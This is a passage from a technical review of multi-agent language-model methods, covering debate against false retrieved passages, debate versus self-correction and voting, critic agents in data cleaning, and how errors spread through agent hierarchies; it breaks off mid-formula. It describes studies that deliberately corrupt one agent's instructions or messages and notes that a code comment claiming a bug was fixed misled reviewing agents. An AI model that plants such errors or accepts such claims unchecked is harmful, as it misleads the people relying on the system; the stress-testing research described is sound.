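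Hu and colleagues used ordinary search results instead of planted errors. On 176 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA for which the retrieved documents lacked the right answer, debate raised accuracy from 12.5% to 29.0%. More rounds didn't help much. TriviaQA accuracy peaked at 62.4% after one round and was 60.6% after four.

The challenger can be useful even when its memory is wrong. In one example, the question is whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The agent with the documents first answers Nina, a girlfriend mentioned in one of them, and the challenger answers Jackie from memory. In the next round, the first agent rereads the documents and finds the correct name, Laurie.

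Hu and colleagues' comparison changes only who sees the documents. Zhou and colleagues' asymmetric design differs from judged debate in several ways, including the judge's task, the number of rounds and the use of confidence, so its results can't show how much of the gain comes from withholding the passage.

### How common false passages are, and when to abstain

The overall scores in the ClashEval debate study give true and false passages equal weight. On that basis, asymmetric debate beats few-shot answering on GPT-4o, 74.6% to 70.8%. But a search tool that returned false passages half the time would be of little use. If *f* is the share of false passages, then

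overall accuracy = (1 − *f*) × accuracy on true passages + *f* × accuracy on false passages.

If 5% of passages were false, few-shot answering on GPT-4o would score 96.5%, asymmetric debate 92.7% and one round of judged debate 69.4%. Asymmetric debate would score higher than few-shot answering only if more than 28% of passages were false. That threshold is 11% for Haiku, 15% for GPT-3.5, 17% for Llama 3.3 and 61% for Sonnet. These figures weight all mistakes equally. In medicine, repeating a false dose could be much worse than overlooking a true one, which would justify more distrust of the supplied passage.

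Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they score abstentions, which further complicates the comparison. If an abstention counts as wrong, the confidence rule can only lower accuracy, because it replaces remembered answers, some of them correct, with no answer. If abstentions are excluded from the calculation, the rule can raise accuracy by removing weak guesses.

Some items appear to be missing from the published percentages. With errors of 20 years, asymmetric debate on GPT-4o scores 47.46%, which is impossible with 60 items but matches 28 correct out of 59. The same arithmetic implies that at least 9 of 300 items are missing for GPT-4o and at least 19 for Haiku. These could be abstentions or failed runs. Counting them as wrong would lower the false-passage scores from 54.5% to 53.0% for GPT-4o and from 49.9% to 46.7% for Haiku, so most of the gain would remain. Reporting correct answers,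 wrong answers and abstentions separately would be more useful, because a user who sees an abstention can check another source.

Confidence may also be useful without debate. Wu and colleagues had the model answer with and without the passage and kept the answer with the higher confidence, after adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when they have a passage. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where either the passage or the model's memory was right. Zhou and colleagues write that their design outperforms methods based on confidence alone, but their results table includes no such method.

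### Newer models

The models in the ClashEval debate study are now old, but newer ones still tend to follow false passages. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues gave false documents to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could answer without help. Most answers followed the document on every dataset except one with blatantly false claims, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. How often a model follows the text depends heavily on the wording and setting. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed the supplied text 98.2% of the time in a single-turn test and 84.0% in a multi-turn version.

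In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three agents and varied how many of them read a false passage. They tested Llama 3.3 and two newer open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on factual, commonsense and moral questions. When all three agents read the passage, debate usually did better than a vote among three answers given separately with the same passage. But it still scored 16 to 45 percentage points lower than a single agent without the passage.

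When only one agent read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded others that would have outvoted it. So it helps to include agents that haven't read the passage, but having them debate may be no better than taking a vote.

These groups didn't drift toward the false answer as the debate went on, unlike the judged debates on ClashEval. One possible reason is that Becker and colleagues gave no agent the job of defending the passage, so a misinformed agent was free to change its answer. Adoption of the misinformed agent's answer was also higher when that agent spoke last (24% to 62%) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). In Zhou and colleagues' asymmetric design, the passage's defender replies to the critic in every round and so always speaks last. It would be easy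 to test the effect of reversing that order.

None of these 2026 studies repeats judged debate at several lengths on the strongest current models, so it is unclear whether those models would decline as Sonnet 3.7 did. A simpler defence has some support. Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

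## Debate compared with self-correction and voting

Ten agents that debate for three rounds make thirty model calls, so if they beat a single call, the gain may come entirely from the extra computation rather than the exchange of arguments. To test this, researchers can have the same agents vote without talking, or have each agent revise its own answer without seeing the others'. Two experiments from 2026 used controls of this kind and reached opposite results. In one, identical agents solving exam problems did better when they revised alone than when they debated. In the other, a critic that checked claims about a data table did far better than a vote.

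### Revising with peers, alone or with noise

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, built teams of ten copies of one small open model. Each agent answers alone in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, it receives its previous answer and a request to revise it. Agents in the debate condition also see their nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. Agents in the self-correction condition see nothing else. Agents in the noise condition see reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthens the prompt without adding information about the question.

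In all three conditions, the result is the most common of the ten final answers. Self-correction is therefore also an ensemble here. It makes as many calls as debate and differs only in that its agents don't see their peers' work.

The questions come from GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into GSM8K problems, and from MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

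| Benchmark and model | One call | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
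| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate beats a single call in four of the six rows, including by 33 points for Qwen on GSM-Hard. But self-correction scores higher than debate in every row, and debate uses 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent reads nine other solutions. Even the noise condition beats debate in five rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that agents may have picked up useful bits of arithmetic from the unrelated solutions.

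Some of these differences may be noise. Apart from Qwen on GSM-Hard, which had 1,017 problems, each row covers 100 problems run three times, and the published error margins were calculated as if these were 300 separate problems. Even with that inflated sample size, the Llama differences between debate and self-correction aren't significant. Debate's 6-point deficit with Qwen on MMLU-Hard comes largely from one run that scored 54%, while the other two scored 63% and 65%. At a higher temperature, debate scored slightly higher than self-correction there, 61.7% to 60.0%. Debate's deficit with Ministral on GSM-Hard is much too large to dismiss as noise, since the best debate run scored 23% and the worst self-correction run 44%.

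The large gains from revision may be partly due to the first prompt limiting reasoning to four lines, a limit the published revision prompt doesn't repeat. When Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed ten times as much output in a single call and told the model to verify its work, Qwen's score on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% to 43.5%. On MMLU-Hard, the long single call beat debate for all three models. With Ministral it scored 70.0%, the best result of any procedure, using about 1,500 tokens.

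### Correct answers lost and wrong answers fixed

The vulnerability rate is the share of correct answers that agents abandon in a round of debate, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that they fix. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents had a vulnerability rate of 70.0% and a recovery rate of 10.7% in the last round. In a third of all cases, self-correction solved a problem that debate got wrong. In 56% of those cases, most of the debating agents had been right before they saw each other's work.

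It isn't clear why Ministral abandoned so many correct answers on GSM-Hard when it abandoned only 14.8% on MMLU-Hard. Debate also scored very poorly in an earlier MMLU-Hard run, but 82.2% of the final-round outputs had hit a 350-token limit before stating an answer, and raising the limit removed most of the deficit. GSM-Hard kept the 350-token limit, but at most 0.9% of outputs were unreadable, so truncation can't explain the poor result there.

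For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, recovery (18.9%) was higher than vulnerability (12.9%). Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the exchange helped individual agents and that the vote then wasted the benefit. That doesn't follow, because the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If a share *p* of the agents is right, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*) × recovery − *p* × vulnerability.

About 60% of Qwen's agents were right at that stage, so a round corrected 0.40 × 18.9% = 7.6% of all answers and changed 0.60 × 12.9% = 7.7% from right to wrong. This left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

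Agents also abandon correct answers when no peers are involved. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents gave up 6.9% of their correct answers when debating and 6.2% when revising alone. In a follow-up with a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the study's measure of conformity also overstates peer influence, because it counts every agent that agrees with the most common peer answer, including those that already held it. The measure reached 97.4% in a round in which only 2.2% of agents changed their answers.

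Debate did beat self-correction in two smaller tests. The reasoning model scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after self-correction, a difference of three questions. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after self-correction, so different models may benefit from debating each other. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same team scored lower after debate (48.0%) than after self-correction (54.5%).

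### Why exchange between copies can cancel out

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical argument for expecting no gain on average. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds the team's answers, including its own, to its counts. In a team of five such agents, it can expect three right answers and two wrong ones, so its new belief in the right answer is on average

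(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6.

An actual round may split five to zero or one to four, which moves the belief up or down, but the average does not change, so the process is a martingale.

The result concerns each agent's chance of being right. The final vote can become slightly less accurate after debate, because the agents have all been influenced by the same answers and tend to be wrong together. With the counts above, a vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 67.5% after one round.

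The argument assumes a fixed list of possible answers. It also assumes that an agent's peers hold, on average, the same belief as the agent, which is true of identical agents that all see each other. Most importantly, it assumes that agents update by counting answers, giving a peer's answer the same weight whether its reasoning is sound or absurd. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has neither a fixed list of answers nor a count to update, so the result needn't hold there.

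Choi and colleagues tested five-agent teams on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single call, 76.9% with a vote and no debate, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Llama-3.1-8B followed a similar pattern, at 62.0%, 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%, except that five rounds of debate still beat a single call. The researchers report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. On simple arithmetic, however, the accuracy of Qwen's vote fell from 99% before debate to 67% after five rounds, below the 81.4% of a single call, so debate seems to have done harm there rather than having no effect.

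*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which debate can amplify a correct answer. In this theory, agents' answers are independent given the concept behind the question, and a correct response in one round raises expected accuracy in the next, compared with a round that contains no correct response. Debate could still produce no average gain if wrong answers mislead agents as strongly as right answers help them.

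Debate needs something that favours the right answer to produce a gain. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%. They then tried two versions without the key, in which agents either kept any answer that matched the majority or sometimes copied the majority's answer. These reached 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote.

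*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for an agent's own critique of what it reads. Suppose the agent in the example also adds five units of belief from its critique. If four of them go to the right answer on average, its expected belief in that answer rises to (6 + 3 + 4)/20 = 0.65. If three do, it stays at 0.6, and if two do, it falls to 0.55. Reading the arguments therefore helps only if the agent's critique gives the right answer a larger share than its existing belief does. Later critiques change the belief less because each is added to a larger total.

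Confidence could play the same role. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief drifts upward if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence is correlated with correctness. The small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study would be poor candidates for this, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of their first-round confidence scores were the maximum, 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness never exceeded 0.17.

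### A critic that can consult the table

In data cleaning, an agent can check a claim by looking at the data. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, a study from Meta, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) paired a generator with a critic. For their main test, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to find the faulty cells in 100 tables of public data with planted typos, missing values and other errors.

The generator lists the cells it considers wrong. In an invented example, it might flag "Sprngfield" in a column of cities and a 0 in a column of complaint counts. The critic, which also has the table, compares each flagged cell with its surroundings and replies with a verdict and evidence. Here it should uphold the flag on the misspelt city and reject the one on the zero, because having no complaints is normal. It also looks for errors that the generator missed. The generator then revises its list,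 and the exchange can run for three rounds.

Precision is the share of flagged cells that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong cells that get flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Procedure | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.191 | 0.279 | 0.172 | 4,539 |
| Vote of three samples | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.149 | 7,485 |
| Vote of five samples | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.158 | 12,519 |
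| Debate | 0.465 | 0.685 | 0.441 | 28,558 |

Debate beat the single agent on 80 of the 100 tables. Voting didn't help, because the samples tended to overlook the same cells and a majority rule throws out an error that only one sample has found. Debate used 2.3 times as many tokens as the five-sample vote. But voting did no better with five samples than with three, so matching debate's token use with about eleven samples seems unlikely to close the gap.

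Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false alarms. That can explain the rise in precision, but removing flags can't raise recall, which more than doubled, so the debate must also have found many errors that the first pass missed. A single agent told to look again might find them too, but the study has no such control for error detection. Its results make voting an unlikely explanation for the gain, but they don't rule out self-correction, which did very well in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

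The gain also varies a lot between models. F1 rose by only about 0.075 for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 seemed to rise from 0.078 to 0.388, but 87 of its 100 single-agent results had scored zero because a program couldn't read the output. With stricter formatting instructions, the single agent scored 0.374. For Claude, the advantage shrank to 0.10 on 15 tables of 10,000 rows.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared debate with repeated sampling from one model, using the same number of tokens for each. The task was to spot mistakes in other models' responses. They paired different models and told them to supply missing evidence and concede good points. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, this collaborative debate beat repeated sampling. It scored 83.5 on F2, a version of F1 that gives recall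 more weight, against 81.0 for the better model alone. When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, the score fell to 62.1, and the transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

The collaborative debate looks somewhat better when scored by F2 than by F1. In a single run with this pair, its F2 was 4.1 points above the better model's, but its F1 was only 1.4 points higher. Its scores on the mathematics task imply that it caught every faulty response, but that over a third of the responses it flagged were not faulty.

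### When objections do harm

On other cleaning tasks, the Meta study's critic either didn't help or made results worse. When the agents had to write a sequence of cleaning operations, debate lowered the share of operations that referred to real columns from 0.912 to 0.785 for Qwen3 and from 0.800 to 0.645 for DeepSeek. Claude's share barely changed. Each model had at most 50 tasks, and none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Claude had to fill in missing values, debate made seven correct answers wrong and corrected one wrong answer.

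In the transcripts, an aggressive critic made an average of 23.5 criticisms per task, and Claude, as the generator, agreed with 95.3% of them. About half of the operations the debate added were meant to fix problems that didn't exist. Changing the critic's instructions didn't reliably help. For example, a critic with a checklist checked whether a proposed value already appeared in the table, which is a poor test for a missing value. It rejected 66.3% of valid answers.

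Parmar and colleagues propose a condition for when debate helps. Let *g* be the share of items the generator gets right, *c* the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and *r* the chance that the generator repairs an error once the critic has caught it. Debate helps if

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* > *g* × (1 − *c*).

The left side is the share of items changed from wrong to right, and the right side is the share changed from right to wrong. This is the same balance as recovery against vulnerability, with recovery split into catching an error and fixing it. For example, if a critic is right 80% of the time, the generator starts with 20% of items right, and every caught error gets fixed, the critic corrects 64% of items and ruins 4%. If the generator instead starts with 90% right and only a fifth of repairs succeed, the same critic corrects 1.6% and ruins 18%.

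This is a sensible way to account for results, but the evidence that it can predict them is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports correct predictions for all nine of its task types, yet its table of predictions rates the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low". Claude was already right 98% of the time at matching records, so the critic would have to be right more often than that, and we can't tell from a rating of "high" whether it was. In a separate numerical check on the faulty-cell task, the paper uses the debate's own precision as the critic's accuracy, so the prediction depends partly on the result it is meant to predict.

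The condition still helps to explain why the two experiments disagree. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents all had the same job and the same information, so nine other answers gave each agent little more than a vote count. The table critic had a different job from the generator and could test each claim against something outside the conversation, which breaks the symmetry the neutrality argument depends on. But debate can fail even when answers are checkable in principle. Parmar and colleagues class arithmetic as easy to verify and expect debate to help, yet Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents lost the most on arithmetic. Those agents could have redone the sums, but the prompt only asked them to use the other opinions as advice. The two experiments also used very different models, so the critic's access to the table may not be the whole explanation.

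Parmar and colleagues also tested debate with a critic that could run code on the table. On the task of writing cleaning operations, Claude alone scored 0.814, ordinary debate 0.743, and debate with this critic 0.817. When the generator also ignored any objection that didn't cite specific evidence, the score rose to 0.867, significantly better than Claude alone. An agent that checked its own work with the same code tool scored 0.801, and they conclude that a separate critic is essential. But it is fairer to compare that agent with debate that added only the tool, which scored 1.6 points higher. Most of the gap between 0.801 and 0.867 came with the rule about evidence, which they didn't try on the agent that checked itself.

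## Hierarchies and the spread of errors between agents

The experiments so far perturbed the prompt or a supplied passage. A hierarchy is also meant to protect against mistakes that an agent makes when the input is fine. In the baker problem, the specialist that works out 6 trays of 8 rolls might return 42. The coordinator still has the original problem, so it can redo the multiplication and get 48. The coordinator has no such advantage when the prompt contains a typo, because it reads the same misspelt text as the specialists.

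Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, distinguish common exposure, where every agent that reads the shared input receives the same error, from localized exposure, where only one agent receives it. (They are not the Yu and colleagues who measured correlated votes.)

Of the two main studies of how errors spread through hierarchies, one plants errors in a single agent's work and the other tracks the errors agents make on ordinary tasks. They can show whether a coordinator catches errors already inside the system, but not whether the system withstands a misspelt or false input, because neither study perturbs the input.

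### One faulty agent in each team

The earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It made one agent in each system faulty, without telling the others, using two methods. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite the agent's instructions so that the agent keeps its role but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but intercepts its messages and replaces some of the lines, by default a fifth of those in each message, with faulty ones.

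AutoInject controls the error rate much better than AutoTransform. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to request syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines of code, GPT-3.5 added them to only 1.6% on average.

The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of chatbot responses. Each structure had two systems:

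| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Mean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent hands its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7 |
| Agents who talk as equals | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or the solver | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues use "flat" to describe agents that talk as equals, which is different from the single-call flat scaffold. The losses are averages over both models, both ways of introducing errors and all four tasks.

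Hierarchies' scores fell the least with every model and method. The clean scores of the three structures were within 3 points of each other on GPT-3.5 and within 1 point on GPT-4o, so the smaller drops were not simply due to lower clean scores. The result also held for the open model Llama 3.1 70B, on which hierarchies lost 9.2 points with AutoTransform and 20.5 with AutoInject, while the other structures lost between 35 and 62.

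### What the hierarchies had in common

Two systems per structure is a small sample, and Self-collaboration and SPP only handle programming. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT is therefore the only chain and Camel is the only flat system.

The two hierarchies are also quite different from each other. MAD, short for multi-agent debate, has two debaters and a judge, so it would normally count as a debate scaffold. AgentVerse, with its planner, solver and critic, is closer to a coordinator with specialists. Their results on the programming problems differ a lot, as the scores for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject show:

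| System | Structure | Without errors | With errors | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Equals | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Equals | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | Hierarchy (judged debate) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a chain, although AgentVerse started from a higher score. The hierarchies' advantage here comes mostly from MAD.

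MAD's judge has a second debater's answer to compare with the faulty one. Huang and colleagues explain the resilience of hierarchies in general in much the same way, saying that the higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask. If that's right, the protection comes from redundancy, and a hierarchy that divides the work wouldn't necessarily be protected. In the banking study, for example, each specialist covered a different risk, so the synthesis call had no second liquidity analysis to compare with the first.

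Some systems did better with planted errors. AutoInject improved results in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model. Seven of those 10 involved MAD or AgentVerse, and these gains lower the average loss for hierarchies. In one case, an agent had written a faulty Fibonacci function, and AutoInject added another mistake. A second agent noticed only the added mistake, but the rewrite it asked for fixed both. Huang and colleagues suggest that an injected error can also break up a repetitive exchange in a debate. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because three of the four tests have only 50 to 100 items.

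### Faulty coordinators and extra checkers

In these main experiments, the faulty agent was never the planner or the judge. Huang and colleagues corrupted higher-level agents in separate tests, and this generally did more harm. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager lowered the programming score to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty coder. In Camel, the score fell to 25.3 when the agent that gives instructions was corrupted, compared with 29.3 for the assistant that follows them.

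The most extreme result comes from AgentVerse on the 50 arithmetic questions. When AutoTransform corrupted only the solver, the system got 16% right. Accuracy fell to 14% when the critic was also corrupted, and to 2%, or one correct answer, when the planner was corrupted along with the solver. With AutoInject, adding a corrupted planner lowered the score by only one question more than adding a corrupted critic.

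*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) also argues, based on failures in four application areas, that centralized systems are fragile mainly because the coordinator breaks down. A weak coordinator may do less damage than one with a wrong plan. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams with a weaker coordinator and stronger workers beat the reverse arrangement in all three model families tested, though only by 2 to 5 points on 100 web-browsing tasks.

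Systems without a hierarchy can also have a checker. AutoTransform cut the programming score of the Self-collaboration chain from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then added an "Inspector", an agent that reads and corrects every message, which raised the score to 74.4. Telling the existing agents to challenge what they receive instead raised it to 70.7. Using both measures raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss without changing the order in which the agents work.

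How well a checker works depends on what it can test. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, and injected syntax errors lower its score by only 0.6 points, compared with 35.3 for semantic errors. Reviewing agents without such a test can be easily misled. In all six systems, a code comment claiming the bug was fixed could lead the reviewer to accept code that was still wrong.

### Five architectures on six agent tasks

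The second study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, is larger and uses newer models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. It covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, benchmark and architecture, when Google summarized it in January 2026. The revised version covers 260. The tasks require many steps and the use of tools.

Four of its five architectures roughly match families of scaffold:

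| Architecture | Closest family | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Flat | One agent works in a loop with tools |
| Independent | Ensemble, but without a vote | Three agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs |
| Decentralized | Debate | Three agents exchange views for three rounds and seek a consensus |
| Centralized | Hierarchical | A coordinator directs three workers for up to five rounds |
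| Hybrid | None exactly | A coordinator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages |

The single agent takes many steps, so it is flat only in that it doesn't coordinate with other agents. None of the architectures is meta-adaptive, and we can infer little about voting ensembles from the independent agents.

The next table gives the single agent's success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for three of the architectures. The decentralized figure for Terminal-Bench is calculated from the published scores of the individual models.

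| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
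| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

At the extremes, the coordinator raised success on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent agents lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average relative change across all benchmarks and multi-agent architectures was −0.3%.

The execution logs suggest why the two tasks differ so much. In Finance Agent, one worker can research regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines findings that a single agent would have to collect one at a time. PlanCraft tasks are often short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate workers, although every agent could already see the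 inventory and looking up the recipe was instantaneous.

The coordinator beat the debate on only two of the six benchmarks, Finance Agent and SWE-bench Verified. If catching errors mattered most, it should have won fairly consistently.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The strongest-looking evidence for coordinators is a measure the paper calls trace-level error amplification. It is meant to capture how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents. The researchers estimate it by analysing the tokens in traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did during a task. A single agent has a value of 1.0 by definition. Independent agents reach 17.2 (95% interval 14.3 to 20.1), and centralized teams reach 4.4 (3.8 to 5.0).

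This doesn't mean independent agents fail 17 times as often as the single agent. The single agent already fails on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have only 1.9 times its failure rate.

The paper also defines a task-level amplification, which is simply the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. It puts this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates it publishes give slightly lower values:

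| Architecture | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to single agent | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 | 263% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 | 515% |

Independent agents do worst on both measures, but otherwise the measures don't agree well. The decentralized teams have nearly twice the trace-level amplification of the centralized ones but fail slightly less often.

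The trace-level figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. The paper reports no coordination failures among independent agents, since they don't coordinate, yet gives them the highest amplification. They also take only 58% more turns than a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something much narrower than total work.

The earlier version, with 180 configurations, gave readers even more reason to be confused. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* drew on that version and describes 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of error rates. It notes that they aren't literal values of its own theorem, under which three independent workers could at most triple the failure rate.

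The paper's counts of specific errors are more useful for judging what coordinators catch. Agents left out information established earlier in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated and 8.3% when a coordinator checked their work. The rates of logical contradiction, in the same order, were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. Coordinators therefore seem to catch some mistakes, but on average the centralized teams still completed no more tasks than a single agent. This may be because coordination used up effort that the tasks needed.

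### The cost of coordination

The last column of the table shows what the paper calls coordination overhead. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a centralized team 27.7, which is 285% more. Hybrid teams averaged 44.3 turns but did not have a higher success rate than centralized or decentralized teams.

The paper says that it matched the computing budgets of single agents and teams, at a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other details make this doubtful. The listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, three debaters up to 27 in total, and the workers of a centralized team up to 45 in total. The reported success rates and successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that centralized teams used about 3.1 times as many tokens as a single agent, and hybrid teams about 4.8 times as many. Perhaps the researchers matched only reasoning tokens and left out the messages between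 agents.

If the teams did have more computation available than the single agent, their failure to beat it on average is stronger evidence against them. Some of their gain on Finance Agent could also come from the extra computation, as could gains from debate when researchers compare it only with a single call.

### The 45% threshold

The paper reports that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination overhead stays the same.

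The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Two of its terms matter here: the number of agents, with a coefficient of 0.040, and the product of that number and the single agent's success, with a coefficient of −0.236. The formula measures success in standard deviations from the average, so more agents stop helping at

0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

standard deviations above average. The average single agent already succeeds on about 46% of tasks, so the threshold should be slightly higher than that. The coefficient of 0.040 is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself allows thresholds from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

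The product term is statistically significant in the simplest analysis (*p* = 0.004), but not when the analysis allows for the fact that all the configurations share just six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). The paper still describes the declining benefit of extra agents as its most robust finding, because the coefficient for single-agent success alone remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, which means that teams also tend to do well on tasks that one agent does well. That isn't evidence that adding agents hurts performance.

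Results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench provide more direct support. According to the paper, the threshold held for 94% of 16 model-benchmark pairs, and the published scores reproduce this figure when the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. In all nine pairs with single-agent success below 45%, the best team did better. This is weak evidence, since each score comes from only 20 tasks and the best of four noisy scores will often beat one. The other seven pairs are more convincing, because in six of them no team beat the single agent.

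The rule is less reliable across benchmarks. On WorkBench, debate outperformed a single agent that already completed 62.9% of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, adding a coordinator lowered performance even though the single agent completed only 34.4% of tasks.

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A model with 4 parameters, using the backbone's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, already reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. Error amplification on its own isn't a significant predictor (*p* = 0.66), although its interaction with single-agent success is. The regression can hardly isolate the effect of amplification, because it uses one amplification value for each architecture across all benchmarks.

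The paper also reports that the predictive model picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from benchmarks already used to train it. It did worse on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best for all three, but hybrid teams scored 6 to 9 points below the actual best.

### What a checking coordinator can stop

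A coordinator can stop an error if it can detect the error and get it fixed. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives an example with three workers that each independently make an error 10% of the time. Without review, the combined result is wrong 27.1% of the time. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers this to 14.3%.

That calculation leaves out inputs that mislead everybody. Suppose this happens on a share *s* of tasks and that the reviewer is misled too. If *n* workers otherwise err with probability *p* and the reviewer catches a share *d* of their errors, the failure rate becomes

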